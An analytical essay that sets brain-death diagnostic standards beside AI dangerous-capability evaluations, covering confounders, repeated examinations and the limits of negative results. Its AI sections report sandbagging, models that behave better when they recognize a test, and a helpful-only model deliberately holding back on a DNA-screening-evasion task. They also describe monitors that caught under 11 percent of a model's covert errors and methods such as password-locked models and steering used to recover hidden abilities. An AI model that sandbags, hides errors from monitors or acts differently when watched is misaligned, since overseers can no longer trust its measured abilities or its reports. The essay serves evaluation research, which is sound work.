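The medical standard is not one exact number. *Guidelines for the assessment and acceptance of potential brain-dead organ donors* lists minimum carbon dioxide levels of 60 mmHg in American guidelines, 50 in British ones and 55 in Brazil. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly which level provides the greatest stimulus, and *Brain death diagnosis and apnea test safety* says only that a rapid rise of 20 mmHg "is believed to provide a maximal stimulus". *Apnea Threshold in Pediatric Brain Death* (2018) describes a child whose results varied from one apnea test to the next, and discusses the implications for the guidelines.

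The US standard has also become stricter. Under the guideline the Cleveland Clinic followed, carbon dioxide had to reach 60 mmHg or rise by 20 mmHg. The current guideline requires both and adds the limit on pH. In the records Migdady and colleagues examined, about 5 percent of the tests that had counted toward a declaration of death would have failed the pH requirement alone. They add that researchers have not properly studied whether some patients who don't breathe at 60 mmHg would start breathing if their blood became more acidic.

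Still, doctors agree on what to measure and are arguing about where to set the limit. They know which sensors carbon dioxide acts on, and they can measure the dose in a blood sample. They also have reason to think raising it much higher would not help, because carbon dioxide begins to sedate the brain at very high levels.

AI evaluators have no such quantity. A token budget is easy to measure, but its effect depends on the tools, the prompts and how the model manages its memory, and nobody knows which combination is best for a given model. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting performance at a range of budgets. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should treat the result as inconclusive, like an apnea test that stopped at 50 mmHg.

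A score that has leveled off is better evidence, but the plateau may reflect the limits of the method. With ordinary summaries, DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 levels between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Kang and colleagues raised its score again by changing how it summarized its work, although an evaluator could reasonably have concluded from the plateau that the model could do no better.

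## Conditions that make a present capability look absent

A strong test can still miss a function or capability if something else suppresses the response. A heavily sedated patient may not breathe even at 60 mmHg of carbon dioxide, and a model that refuses to discuss viruses can fail a virology exam however large its token budget. Such conditions are called confounders, and doctors have to rule out a list of them before they examine a patient for brain death.

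### What doctors rule out first

*The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* (Kondziella, 2020) compares these checks to a red light. Doctors do not proceed until they know what injured the brain, are certain that the damage is irreversible and fatal, and have ruled out anything temporary that could be masking a working brain.

For drugs, the US guideline sets a minimum wait of five half-lives, and Kondziella advises waiting five to seven. The share of a drug left after n half-lives is (1/2)^n, or about 3 percent after five and 0.8 percent after seven. For a sedative with a half-life of 3 hours, Kondziella's range means waiting 15 to 21 hours.

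Waiting five half-lives works only if the half-life is right for the patient. If failing kidneys double it to 6 hours, 15 hours is only two and a half half-lives, and about 18 percent of the drug remains. The amount left also depends on the starting amount. Five half-lives after an overdose of 100 times the usual dose, about three usual doses remain in the body. A blood test avoids both problems. Suthar and colleagues note that the 2023 guideline has specific advice on blood levels of phenobarbital, a long-acting sedative, and on screening blood and urine for drugs.

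Hypothermia can also imitate brain death, so doctors have to warm a hypothermic patient to a normal temperature and then wait at least another 24 hours. Low blood pressure can make a scan misleading as well as an examination, because too little blood may reach the brain to show up on an angiogram. The guideline therefore adds to the systolic minimum given earlier a minimum of 75 mmHg for an adult's average pressure over a heartbeat. It also allows a target close to the patient's usual pressure, if doctors know it. Abnormal blood sugar and salt levels have to be corrected too.

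Some confounders are harder to recognize. Kondziella cites cases that looked like brain death but were caused by poisoning with baclofen, a drug for muscle spasms, or by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain. A patient with severe Guillain-Barré may have a working brain but be unable to move any muscle in response to the doctor.

### Why an unknown cause stops the process

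If doctors don't know what injured the brain, they cannot declare the patient brain-dead, even if every reflex is absent. Kondziella adds that they should stop the brain-death assessment immediately if repeated scans show no major brain injury.

A list of confounders includes only the conditions that somebody thought to put on it. A massive hemorrhage is enough to explain why a patient does not respond. Without an injury like that, something else must be causing the coma, and it may be a reversible condition that is missing from the list.

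A hidden confounder limits what an examination can prove, just as a flawed method limits an evaluation. Let c be the probability that a hidden confounder would suppress every response in a patient whose brain still works, and let m be the share of working brains that the examination misses when there is no confounder. The overall share of working brains that it misses is:

c + (1 − c) × m

If c and m are both 1 percent, the examination misses about 2 percent of working brains. If c is 20 percent and m is still 1 percent, it misses about 21 percent, and even a perfect examination would miss 20 percent. Knowing the cause makes a hidden confounder less likely and also lowers the probability, before the examination, that the brain still works.

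### Refusal and helpful-only models

Refusal is the most familiar confounder in AI testing. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and scored each test twice, the second time counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

| Test | Ordinary score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Level OpenAI treats as a warning sign |
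|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Knowledge usually gained by experience | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

On the third test, which side of the line the model falls on depends on how refusals are treated. The two scores differ by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions.

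Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound, which is sensible when a false negative is the worse error. But a model that refused every question would score 100 percent, so the method can make safety training look like a gain in ability. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in its reported scores mostly to this effect. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested GPT-6 Astra, leaves out refused questions, which assumes that the model would do as well on them as on the ones it answered. On the third test, SecureBio's method would give about 86 percent, still above the line.

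Testing a helpful-only model avoids much of the guesswork, although it doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, OpenAI's helpful-only model scored 0.35 and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. On another, predicting which viruses can enter which cells, the helpful-only model scored 0.45 to the ordinary model's 0.42. Evaluators should therefore run both versions where they can and use the higher score, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

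Helpful-only models can still refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a check of 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, 1,700 of them from a helpful-only version working on biology tasks. Another model graded each transcript for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher read the nine that it flagged. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but then did the task. In two, it decided not to try its hardest at a task that involved evading the safety screening of DNA orders. In the last, the model declined to cheat on a benchmark.

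Anthropic concluded that this reluctance probably had little effect on its findings. The model's doubts did not seem to make its work worse, and it usually pointed out the weaknesses in its answers. Several of the most important tests also involved no harmful task, so the model had no reason to hold back. This last argument is the strongest because it does not depend on judging the model's effort from a transcript.

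Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, reports the same occasional refusals. It also reports that experts who worked with the helpful-only version found that it made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and rarely had new ideas. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the finished model too, but says they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. The company cites weak ideas and poor calibration among its reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a world-leading weapons expert. If removing the refusals made the model worse at science, it introduced a new confounder that affected the weaknesses Anthropic cites for this conclusion.

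### Broken tasks and graders

A capable model can also fail because the test is faulty. In SEC-bench Pro, one of OpenAI's cybersecurity benchmarks, models must find 183 known flaws in the programs that run JavaScript in browsers. OpenAI discovered that the public grading program could not accurately determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, which limited the score any model could reach. OpenAI now uses an AI agent to check the solutions.

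Graders can err in both directions. Anthropic says the automatic scoring of its DNA screening test may reject some approaches that would work and accept others that would not produce a functioning virus. The company plans to retire the test.

Sometimes an odd score is the only sign that something went wrong in a test. On a test of predicting which proteins bind to each other, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0 percent, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent. The newer model may be worse at this task, but a software fault or a change in how it formats its answers could also produce a zero. OpenAI is retiring this test as well, after finding other flaws in it. Evaluators can catch many such faults by running a positive control and reading transcripts of the failures.

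### Models that recognize a test

Many current models can detect that they are probably being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. In 50.6 percent of samples at the maximum reasoning effort, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. At the next lower setting, the figure was 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

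A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic measured this unstated awareness in Mythos 5 in three ways. It looked for patterns in the model's internal activity associated with being tested, used software that translates this activity into words, and asked the model afterward how likely it was that the situation had been a test. All three methods found high rates of awareness across the company's behavioral tests, but they agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed it. Scenarios based on real coding sessions produced the least awareness.

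When Anthropic suppressed one of the internal patterns, Mythos 5 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more. This suggests that awareness of being tested had been making the model look better behaved. The effect on measured ability is less clear. In one biology transcript, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 recognized that it was in an evaluation and gave this as one of its reasons for helping, so awareness may have raised its score. Evidence that a model recognized a test is therefore a reason to doubt the result, but it does not show that the model could have done better.

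### Recovering abilities that a model hides

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the most worrying confounder because it could be selective. A model might do well on every ordinary test and badly only on those that would trigger stronger safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this could arise. A model might hide an ability strategically, or a malicious developer might train it to do so. It could also happen by accident, if training meant to produce a helpful-only model removed its open refusals but left it giving deliberately poor answers.

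Researchers study this with password-locked models, which perform well only when given a password. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarize the early results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced these models and found that fine-tuning reliably recovered the ability. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods in *The Elicitation Game*. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover the ability, but only fine-tuning did so for writing code. Steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, failed.

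Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, then tested whether evaluators could tell which models were sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three were not sandbagging but had quirks that might arouse suspicion. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they underperformed.

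In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers. It then caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, while random guessing would average 2.5.

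The team did much better at recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two groups apart. But a developer choosing safeguards doesn't need to know whether a model was hiding anything. The developer can train the model briefly, test it again and act on the higher of the two scores.

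This remedy requires a correct answer to the task itself. Training the models on other tasks, where they had not been underperforming, did not work, and neither did training them not to refuse. In the game, a stronger model supplied the correct answers. A developer testing its most capable model may have no stronger model to use, and if nobody has yet done the task, even experts could not write a correct answer.

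Taylor and colleagues share Redwood Research's doubt about whether results on deliberately limited models carry over to other models, and they warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock. The sandbagging models in the main game all came from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the tests had clear correct answers. The experiment used ten models, including those from a practice game, and one blue team, which is too few to provide a reliable detection rate.

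### Restoring performance without retraining

Le and colleagues return to steering, the method that had failed in *The Elicitation Game*. Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which we can call h. The researchers record these numbers when the model is trying and when it is underperforming, and use the average difference to define a direction, v, with length 1. They then replace h with:

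h − (h · v)v + t v

The term h · v measures how far the model's activity lies along the direction, and t is that measurement's value when the model is trying. The formula replaces the current value with t and leaves everything else unchanged. The researchers call this reference-grafting and apply it at a few chosen layers of the model. Two to five pairs of examples are enough to find the direction.

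In tests on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. Changing the models' activity in a random direction recovered none of the gap.

Results from one model help to explain the earlier failures. The model's accuracy stayed low until the inserted value was about 61 percent of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, and then rose sharply. An evaluator who changed the activity too little would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the model had no hidden capability.

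The method was less successful on some other models. On three that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99, 94 and 44 percent of the gap between locked and unlocked scores. Partial recovery could still produce a false negative. If a model scores 25 percent when locked and 90 percent when unlocked, recovering 44 percent of the gap raises its score only to about 54 percent, which might be below the level that triggers safeguards. Reference-grafting also recovered locked coding ability in three models specialized for code, but it worked less reliably on a general reasoning model. It failed on models that researchers had also altered with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing.

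A more basic limitation is that the evaluator needs examples of the model trying. These examples need not involve dangerous topics, since a direction found with grade-school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects. But the direction depended on how the researchers had made the model underperform. One found for a model told to fail did not work on a model trained to fail. An evaluator who only suspects sandbagging does not know what would have caused it, and may have no example that is certain to show the model's best effort.

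### What developers report about sandbagging

OpenAI and Anthropic both looked for sandbagging in models they released in September 2026. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform and checked whether a second AI model, the monitor, could detect this from Astra's written reasoning. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, the instruction lowered Astra's accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate errors. Under the same instructions, the monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a set of software tasks, it caught none of Astra's deliberate errors.

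The company concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." If a monitor flags 11 percent of deliberate errors and never raises a false alarm, the lack of a flag on any one error has a likelihood ratio of 0.89 for a deliberate error versus an honest one, which is almost no evidence that the model was trying.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that these tests measured what Astra could do when told to, and do not show that it underperforms on its own. It adds that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. When the researchers told the model to underperform and mentioned the monitor, but did not ask it to avoid detection, they saw no attempt at concealment on the multiple-choice questions.

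Anthropic randomly sampled 500 transcripts from biology tests of the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 and 300 from cybersecurity tests of the ordinary version. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. One biology transcript had degenerated into gibberish, apparently by accident. By the rule of three, finding no sandbagging in 800 transcripts implies that the rate of visible sandbagging is below about 0.4 percent.

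The word "visible" limits the bound to what the grader would notice. The same system card reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic calls the check lightweight. It would be more informative if it included a positive control, such as transcripts from a model told to underperform, to see how many the grader caught. The monitors failed in OpenAI's experiment, which was a positive control of this kind.

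### Why a patient is easier to test

Patients do not try to appear dead, and a sedative leaves the body at the same rate whether or not a doctor is waiting for it to clear, so a rule based on earlier patients is a reasonable guide to the next one. A sandbagging model, however, might respond to the attempt to expose it. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons about its strategy could adapt to resist elicitation, which their password-locked models were not built to do. A method's success on password-locked models is therefore weaker evidence about the next model than a drug's measured half-life is about the next patient.

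AI evaluators also have no good equivalent of the known cause in a brain death diagnosis, which gives a reason to expect absence that does not depend on the tests. The closest example in the system cards is a comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic explains that its finding that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could not automate AI research relied on a limit established for a more capable earlier model. If the stronger model was below the threshold, the weaker ones should be too. But that limit came from testing the stronger model, so any confounder in those tests also affects the conclusion about the weaker ones. A developer also cannot use this argument for its most capable model, as Anthropic acknowledged when it assessed Mythos 5 directly.

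Evaluators would have reason to expect a program trained only on chess games to have no knowledge of virology. But general-purpose models learn from a large share of the public internet, and each generation is usually more capable than the last, so a new model's origins mostly suggest that a capability could be present. The tests therefore have to meet a higher standard.

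## What a second examination or a different test adds

An evaluator who needs stronger evidence of absence can repeat the test, use a different one, or have someone else do the testing. Repeating the test can catch a mistake or an unlucky result, and can show that the patient or model has changed. A different test may detect a function that the first one could not. A new examiner may notice something that the first overlooked. None of these helps if the second test misses the function for the same reason the first did.

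Medical rules often combine them. Under the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2011 guideline for children, different attending physicians must carry out the two examinations, which include testing reflexes, but the same physician may do both apnea tests, which check for breathing. The neurologist Eelco Wijdicks points out that many hospitals require two physicians without making clear whether the second has to examine the patient or only watch. A doctor who only watches might notice a skipped step but doesn't provide a second measurement.

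### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose each of two tests misses 5 percent of the cases in which a function or capability is present. If the misses are independent, both miss it in 0.25 percent of those cases (0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose that in 1 percent of cases a shared cause, such as an undetected sedative, defeats both tests. Let m be the overall miss rate of each test and s the share of cases with the shared cause. In the remaining cases, each test misses (m − s)/(1 − s), or about 4 percent, and these misses are independent. The two tests together therefore miss:

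s + (m − s)² / (1 − s)

With m at 5 percent and s at 1 percent, the total is about 1.2 percent, more than four times the figure for independent tests. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding a third test of the same kind lowers it only slightly.

| Number of tests | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared cause in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
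| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

If the tests never raise a false alarm and the starting odds are even, two independent clean results justify a finding of absence at a loss ratio of up to 400. With the shared cause, the limit is about 86, and further tests cannot raise it above 100.

The second test is also less reliable on the cases where it is most needed, which are those the first test missed. It misses about 23 percent of them (1.16 divided by 5), compared with 5 percent overall.

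Requiring two clean results also prevents more correct declarations of absence. If each test wrongly finds a function in 10 percent of the cases where it is absent, and these errors are independent, at least one of the two will do so in 19 percent of those cases.

### What repeated examinations have found

New York's health department used to recommend two brain-death examinations, six hours apart. *Second brain death examination may negatively affect organ donation* (Lustbader et al., 2011) reviewed 1,311 patients, 82 of them children, whom doctors in 100 New York hospitals had pronounced brain-dead. None had regained brainstem function at the second examination, which took place an average of 19.2 hours after the first. As the gap between examinations grew, the share of families who consented to organ donation fell from 57 to 45 percent. In 166 patients, the heart stopped between the examinations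 or after the second one.

The researchers concluded that one examination should be enough for patients over a year old. Lustbader gave "an emphatic 'No'" to the question of whether a second adds anything, according to HealthDay's *Second Brain Death Exam Unnecessary, Study Finds*.

By the rule of three, finding no recoveries in 1,311 patients puts the true rate below about 0.23 percent. This limits how often function reappears between examinations, not how often the first examination is wrong. If the same undetected condition hid a patient's brain function both times, the patient would appear unchanged.

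The study may also have missed patients who improved, since it covered patients whom doctors had pronounced brain-dead. According to the New York State Department of Health (2005), doctors needed either complete clinical findings, including two assessments of the brainstem reflexes, or confirmatory tests to diagnose brain death. If a patient coughed at the second examination, doctors should not have pronounced death, and the patient would not have been in the study.

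The list may have been less strict than this. *Comparison of 1 vs 2 Brain Death Examinations on Time to Death* (Varelas, Rehman and colleagues, 2021) reports that 8 percent of the New York patients had a cardiac arrest between the two examinations. Some of these patients probably never had a second examination, so they may have entered the study after only one. Leaving out the whole 8 percent would raise the bound slightly, to 0.25 percent. The larger problem remains that a study that selects patients by their final diagnosis can find no recoveries even if some patients recovered. The bound holds only if the researchers could also have found patients who appeared brain-dead at the first examination but not at the second.

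Varelas and colleagues' own study covers 266 adults declared brain-dead at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit over 12 years, 122 after one examination and 144 after two. Two examinations delayed the declaration by an average of 20.9 hours. Of the families the organ donation agency approached, 73 percent consented to donation after one examination and 72 percent after two.

This seems to contradict the New York result, but the Detroit study is too small to rule out New York's 12-point difference. With 222 families, the consent rate after one examination could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than after two. The New York correlation could also have other causes. For example, families reluctant to donate may have asked for more time, or slower hospitals may have communicated less well with families. Neither study randomly assigned patients to one or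 two examinations, so it is uncertain whether the delay itself discourages donation.

The Detroit study is also a poor test of whether one examination is enough. Hospital policy required a blood-flow test after a single examination, and 121 of the 122 patients examined once had an ancillary test. The study therefore mostly compared one examination plus a different test with two examinations. The groups also differed in the cause of injury, which was cardiac arrest in 49 percent of the patients examined twice and 4 percent of those examined once. As in New York, the database included only patients whom doctors eventually declared dead.

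However, it contains one useful check. When families declined donation, doctors removed the ventilator, and none of these patients breathed. This group had at most 105 patients, so the true rate of breathing could still be as high as 2.8 percent.

An Italian study avoids part of the selection problem. Italian law requires two half-hour recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEGs), six hours apart, and repeated clinical examinations by a commission of three doctors. Rossi, Mazza and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 428 adult cases at a hospital in Siena over ten years in *Suitability of electroencephalography in brain death determination*. They looked for procedures that the commission had interrupted, so a patient who improved would have appeared in the records.

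The commission interrupted only one procedure, because of doubtful activity in the first EEG. It completed the procedure six hours later, and two neurologists reexamined the recording and agreed that the activity was an artifact. With no recoveries in 428 cases, the upper bound on the recovery rate is 0.70 percent. Six of those patients had a cardiac arrest before the second evaluation, so the more accurate denominator is 422, which gives 0.71 percent.

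The bound applies to a narrow group. The hospital convened the commission only after an earlier examination and a flat EEG, so patients with uncertain findings were already excluded. The study is good evidence that repeating the EEG six hours later rarely changes the result in the remaining patients, but it can't show how often the initial findings of unresponsiveness and a flat EEG are misleading.

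### When repetition helped and when it did not

Some second examinations have found brain function. *A 10-month-old infant with reversible findings of brain death* (Joffe et al., 2009) describes a boy who met all the Canadian criteria 42 hours after he was found underwater in a bathtub, but later began to breathe. *False-Positive Diagnosis of Brain Death Following the Pediatric Guidelines* (Shewmon, 2017) reports that this happened during an apnea test at a second examination, two days after the first.

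The experts who wrote the US children's guideline did not consider the case a failure of their own rules, because Canada did not require a second examination. But they thought a second examination within hours of the first would probably have confirmed brain death. Shewmon replies that if the two examinations had been at least 12 hours apart, the boy would probably have met the US criteria too. By the experts' own account, then, a second examination could have repeated the mistake.

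Shewmon also describes a three-month-old girl who had two flat EEGs and took no breath in two apnea tests, two days apart. She still met the other bedside criteria on days 7, 14 and 21. On day 43 she began to breathe, and she kept breathing until she died of pneumonia four weeks later.

BioEdge's *UK could revise standards for infant brain death after Baby A experience* reports a similar British case, in which doctors had examined a three-month-old several times according to best practice. The pediatrician who reviewed the case suggested, only as a hypothesis, that an infant's skull bones can spread apart as the brain swells, which may spare parts of the brainstem that swelling would destroy in an older patient. If he is right, every examination had the same weakness because of the patient's age, and a more careful examiner would not have avoided it.

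These cases are rare, and nearly all the well-documented ones involve young children, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for adults. But they show that several examinations can agree and still be wrong about whether a loss of function is permanent.

### How accurate the different tests are

A scan of blood flow can reveal a living brain that an examination misses, for example when a sedative has suppressed every reflex while blood still reaches the brain. But the scan measures flow, not function, and it can miss flow that is too faint to detect.

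Evidence about how often this happens is poor. Nguyen and Zainer (2025), in *Incoherence in the Brain Death Guideline Regarding Brain Blood Flow Testing*, cite a reassuring figure of 458 correct results out of 458 for scans that use a radioactive tracer. They attribute it to *Diagnostic accuracy of ancillary tests for death by neurologic criteria*, a review of 137 studies by Neves Briard, Nitulescu and colleagues (2023). If the scans had correctly identified 458 living patients as alive, the rule of three would put the false negative rate below about 0.65 percent.

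The review does not support that bound. Its total of 458 covers all patients with suspected brain death who had any of five types of tracer scan, whether they were dead or alive. A false negative can occur only in a living patient, so the true bound must be higher. Only 14 of the 458 had the type of scan that doctors used in two of the disputed cases below. Even if all 14 had been alive and the scan had been right every time, its false negative rate could still have been as high as 19 percent.

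Neves Briard and colleagues estimated that ancillary tests would correctly identify between 87 and 100 percent of living patients, depending on the kind of test, with wide uncertainty for several tests. They judged 136 of the 137 studies to have an unclear or high risk of bias in at least one respect. Seventy percent of the studies included only patients whom doctors had already diagnosed as dead. In 43 of the 230 comparisons, researchers judged the test against a diagnosis that already depended partly on an ancillary test.

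A newer Canadian study, *Computed Tomography Perfusion and Angiography for Death by Neurologic Criteria* (Chassé, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), is much better designed. Researchers scanned 282 unresponsive patients with severe brain injuries, and two doctors then examined each patient, usually within two hours. The doctors generally did not know the scan results, and the radiologists knew nothing about the patients. Of the 282 patients, 204 met the bedside criteria for death and 78 did not.

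Scans of blood flow through the brainstem looked compatible with death in 20 of the 78 living patients. Scans of the whole brain did so in 6, and scans of the brain's arteries in 7 or 8, depending on the scoring method. Six of the 78 survived to leave the hospital. None of the scans reached the researchers' target of 98 percent accuracy.

A whole-brain scan compatible with death occurred in 7.7 percent of living patients and 93.6 percent of dead ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.08. Such a result therefore divides the odds of remaining function by about 12. It is useful in addition to a complete examination, but if the odds were even before the scan, the result alone would justify a declaration only at a loss ratio of 12 or less.

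Even this design cannot detect an error that the scan and the examination share. Chassé and colleagues judged the scan against the bedside examination, which they acknowledge is imperfect. If an examination wrongly found a patient dead and the scan agreed, they would count the scan as correct.

### When a scan replaces the apnea test

If doctors cannot complete an apnea test, they may use a scan in its place, so the total evidence may be no stronger than usual, and may be weaker.

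Shewmon's report describes a two-year-old boy who had been run over by a car. Two doctors examined him 21.5 hours apart and found no brainstem reflexes. A tracer scan showed no blood flow in the brain. The second doctor began an apnea test but had to stop after two and a half minutes because the boy's oxygen fell too low. His carbon dioxide had reached 57.9 mmHg, just short of the required 60. The guideline allowed the scan to substitute for a completed apnea test, and the doctor declared him dead.

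The parents declined organ donation, and the staff disconnected the ventilator. A few minutes later the boy took three or four breaths. The doctor reconnected the ventilator and withdrew the declaration. Two hours later, after the parents had decided to end life support because of his poor prognosis, he did not breathe and his heart stopped.

Shewmon suspects that low oxygen, perhaps combined with high carbon dioxide, triggered the breaths. Doctors supply oxygen during an apnea test, so they could miss a brainstem that responds only when oxygen is low. A second apnea test would have the same weakness. He also calculates that carbon dioxide would have reached 62 mmHg if the test had continued for another 38 seconds, but nobody knows whether the boy would have breathed in that time.

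Zack Dunlap's case is better known because he recovered. In 2007, at 21, he severely injured his head in an all-terrain vehicle crash. About 39 hours later, a tracer scan appeared to show no blood flow in his brain, and a neurologist found no response to pain and no reflexes in the pupils, corneas or throat. The neurologist could not do an apnea test because Dunlap's heart was beating too slowly, and left out the ice-water test because fluid was leaking from his ear. Doctors declared him brain-dead, and his parents consented to organ donation.

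About four hours later, a cousin who was a nurse scraped the sole of Dunlap's foot with a closed pocketknife, and Dunlap pulled the foot away. He moved his arm across his body when the cousin pressed under one of his fingernails. A doctor then found a corneal reflex, and the hospital canceled the donation. Dunlap went home 48 days after the declaration and now has a steady job and a family.

One explanation is that the doctors misapplied the protocol. They had stopped the sedative propofol less than an hour before the neurological examination, and Dunlap pulled his foot away about five hours after they stopped it. Nguyen and Zainer, who reviewed his records, think sedation is an unlikely explanation because doctors restarted the drug at the same dose soon after he moved, and hours later he still had reflexes and made purposeful movements. Their argument is reasonable, but the drug and the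 very high pressure in his skull could together have suppressed responses that the drug alone would not have.

Another explanation is that the radiologist misread the scan. Nguyen sent the images to three specialists without telling them about the case. Two saw faint blood flow and one saw none in the upper part of the brain, so the scan was ambiguous even to experts. Nguyen and Zainer also think Dunlap's slow heartbeat made the flow look fainter than it was. If so, the slow heartbeat that prevented the apnea test also made the scan that replaced it misleading.

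Nguyen and Zainer blame the guideline, because it allowed a diagnosis based on a single scan when other tests were missing. The evidence seems to support some combination of these explanations.

### The dispute over Jahi McMath

Jahi McMath was 13 when she had a hemorrhage and a cardiac arrest after throat surgery in California in December 2013. Two doctors examined her on successive days and concluded that she was brain-dead, and an EEG and a later blood-flow scan were consistent with their conclusion. Her family rejected the diagnosis and moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows a religious exemption. She died there in June 2018, after more than four years on a ventilator.

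Shewmon came to believe the diagnosis had been wrong. A brain scan nine months after the injury showed much better preserved tissue than he would have expected if blood flow had stopped completely, and McMath went through puberty, which requires a working hypothalamus. He also analyzed 48 videos her family had recorded and concluded that she moved the body part she was asked to move more often than chance could explain. But when he examined her himself in December 2014, he found no responses and no brainstem reflexes.

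He argues that blood flow in 2013 had been too weak for her brain to work but strong enough to keep much of it alive. If so, the weak flow would have caused errors in all the tests. Both examinations and the EEG would have found no brain function because the brain was not working, and the scan would have found no blood flow because the flow was too faint to detect. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope also believes that her doctors followed the accepted standards and that the standards were inadequate.

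Someone could instead blame how doctors apply the standards. The guidelines tell doctors to exclude severe hormonal disturbances, but Shewmon says hospitals rarely test the thyroid and adrenal glands before diagnosing brain death. He thinks treating McMath's thyroid and adrenal deficiencies helped her improve later.

Defenders of the original diagnosis reply that her movements came from the spinal cord and that she never regained consciousness. The family's videos are weak evidence because the family chose when to record. The best way to settle the question was for an independent team of specialists in severely impaired consciousness to observe her repeatedly, but none ever did. The preserved tissue is stronger evidence. It shows that parts of her brain survived, but not that she could understand a request.

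### The Academy's position and its critics

The American Academy of Neurology once claimed a perfect record, but only for cases in which doctors had followed the guidelines. In its position statement, *Brain death, the determination of brain death, and member guidance* (Russell, Epstein and colleagues, 2019), the Academy also said that it knew of no more accurate standard.

The claim depends on what counts as following the guidelines. Shewmon quotes the pediatric guideline's lead author, who attributed reports of survival to diagnostic error. If every recovery is taken as proof of a doctor's mistake, no recovery can be evidence against the guidelines. Shewmon therefore published the completed checklist for the two-year-old boy, whose case is hard to reconcile with the Academy's statement.

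The Academy reasonably argues that a guideline is not to blame when doctors ignore it, and some reported recoveries did involve skipped steps or overlooked confounders. Reviewers could judge this more fairly if they did not yet know what happened to the patient when they checked whether doctors had followed the rules.

A second examiner can catch mistakes in applying the rules, such as a skipped reflex test or a sedative that someone forgot to stop. But if the rules themselves are flawed, a second examiner who follows them will probably reach the same wrong conclusion.

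### Benchmarks, expert panels and outside testers

AI developers also do further checks when a test finds no dangerous capability. They run several benchmarks, ask panels of specialists for their judgment, and sometimes give early access to outside organizations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

Several benchmarks can share one weakness. OpenAI's four tests of laboratory knowledge covered different material, but refusals lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on all of them. A developer that runs ten benchmarks on different subjects with the same prompts, tools and token budget still tests only one method of elicitation.

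An expert panel can correct a grading program that rejects good answers. But panel members who only read transcripts, like the specialists who reviewed Dunlap's scan, can disagree about what the record shows but can't recover anything the original test failed to capture. Experts who question the model themselves can gather new evidence.

Outside testers usually have less interest in a quick release than the developer's own staff. But they may test the same snapshot, or saved version, of the model. If the developer then trains the model further, neither group's tests will cover what it learns afterward. Outside testers may also have little time. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, which would rule out any method that takes weeks.

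Testers also learn from the same research, which usually improves their work but spreads blind spots too. Before Kang and colleagues changed how MiMo summarized its progress, two careful teams using ordinary summaries could have agreed on an estimate of its hacking ability that was too low.

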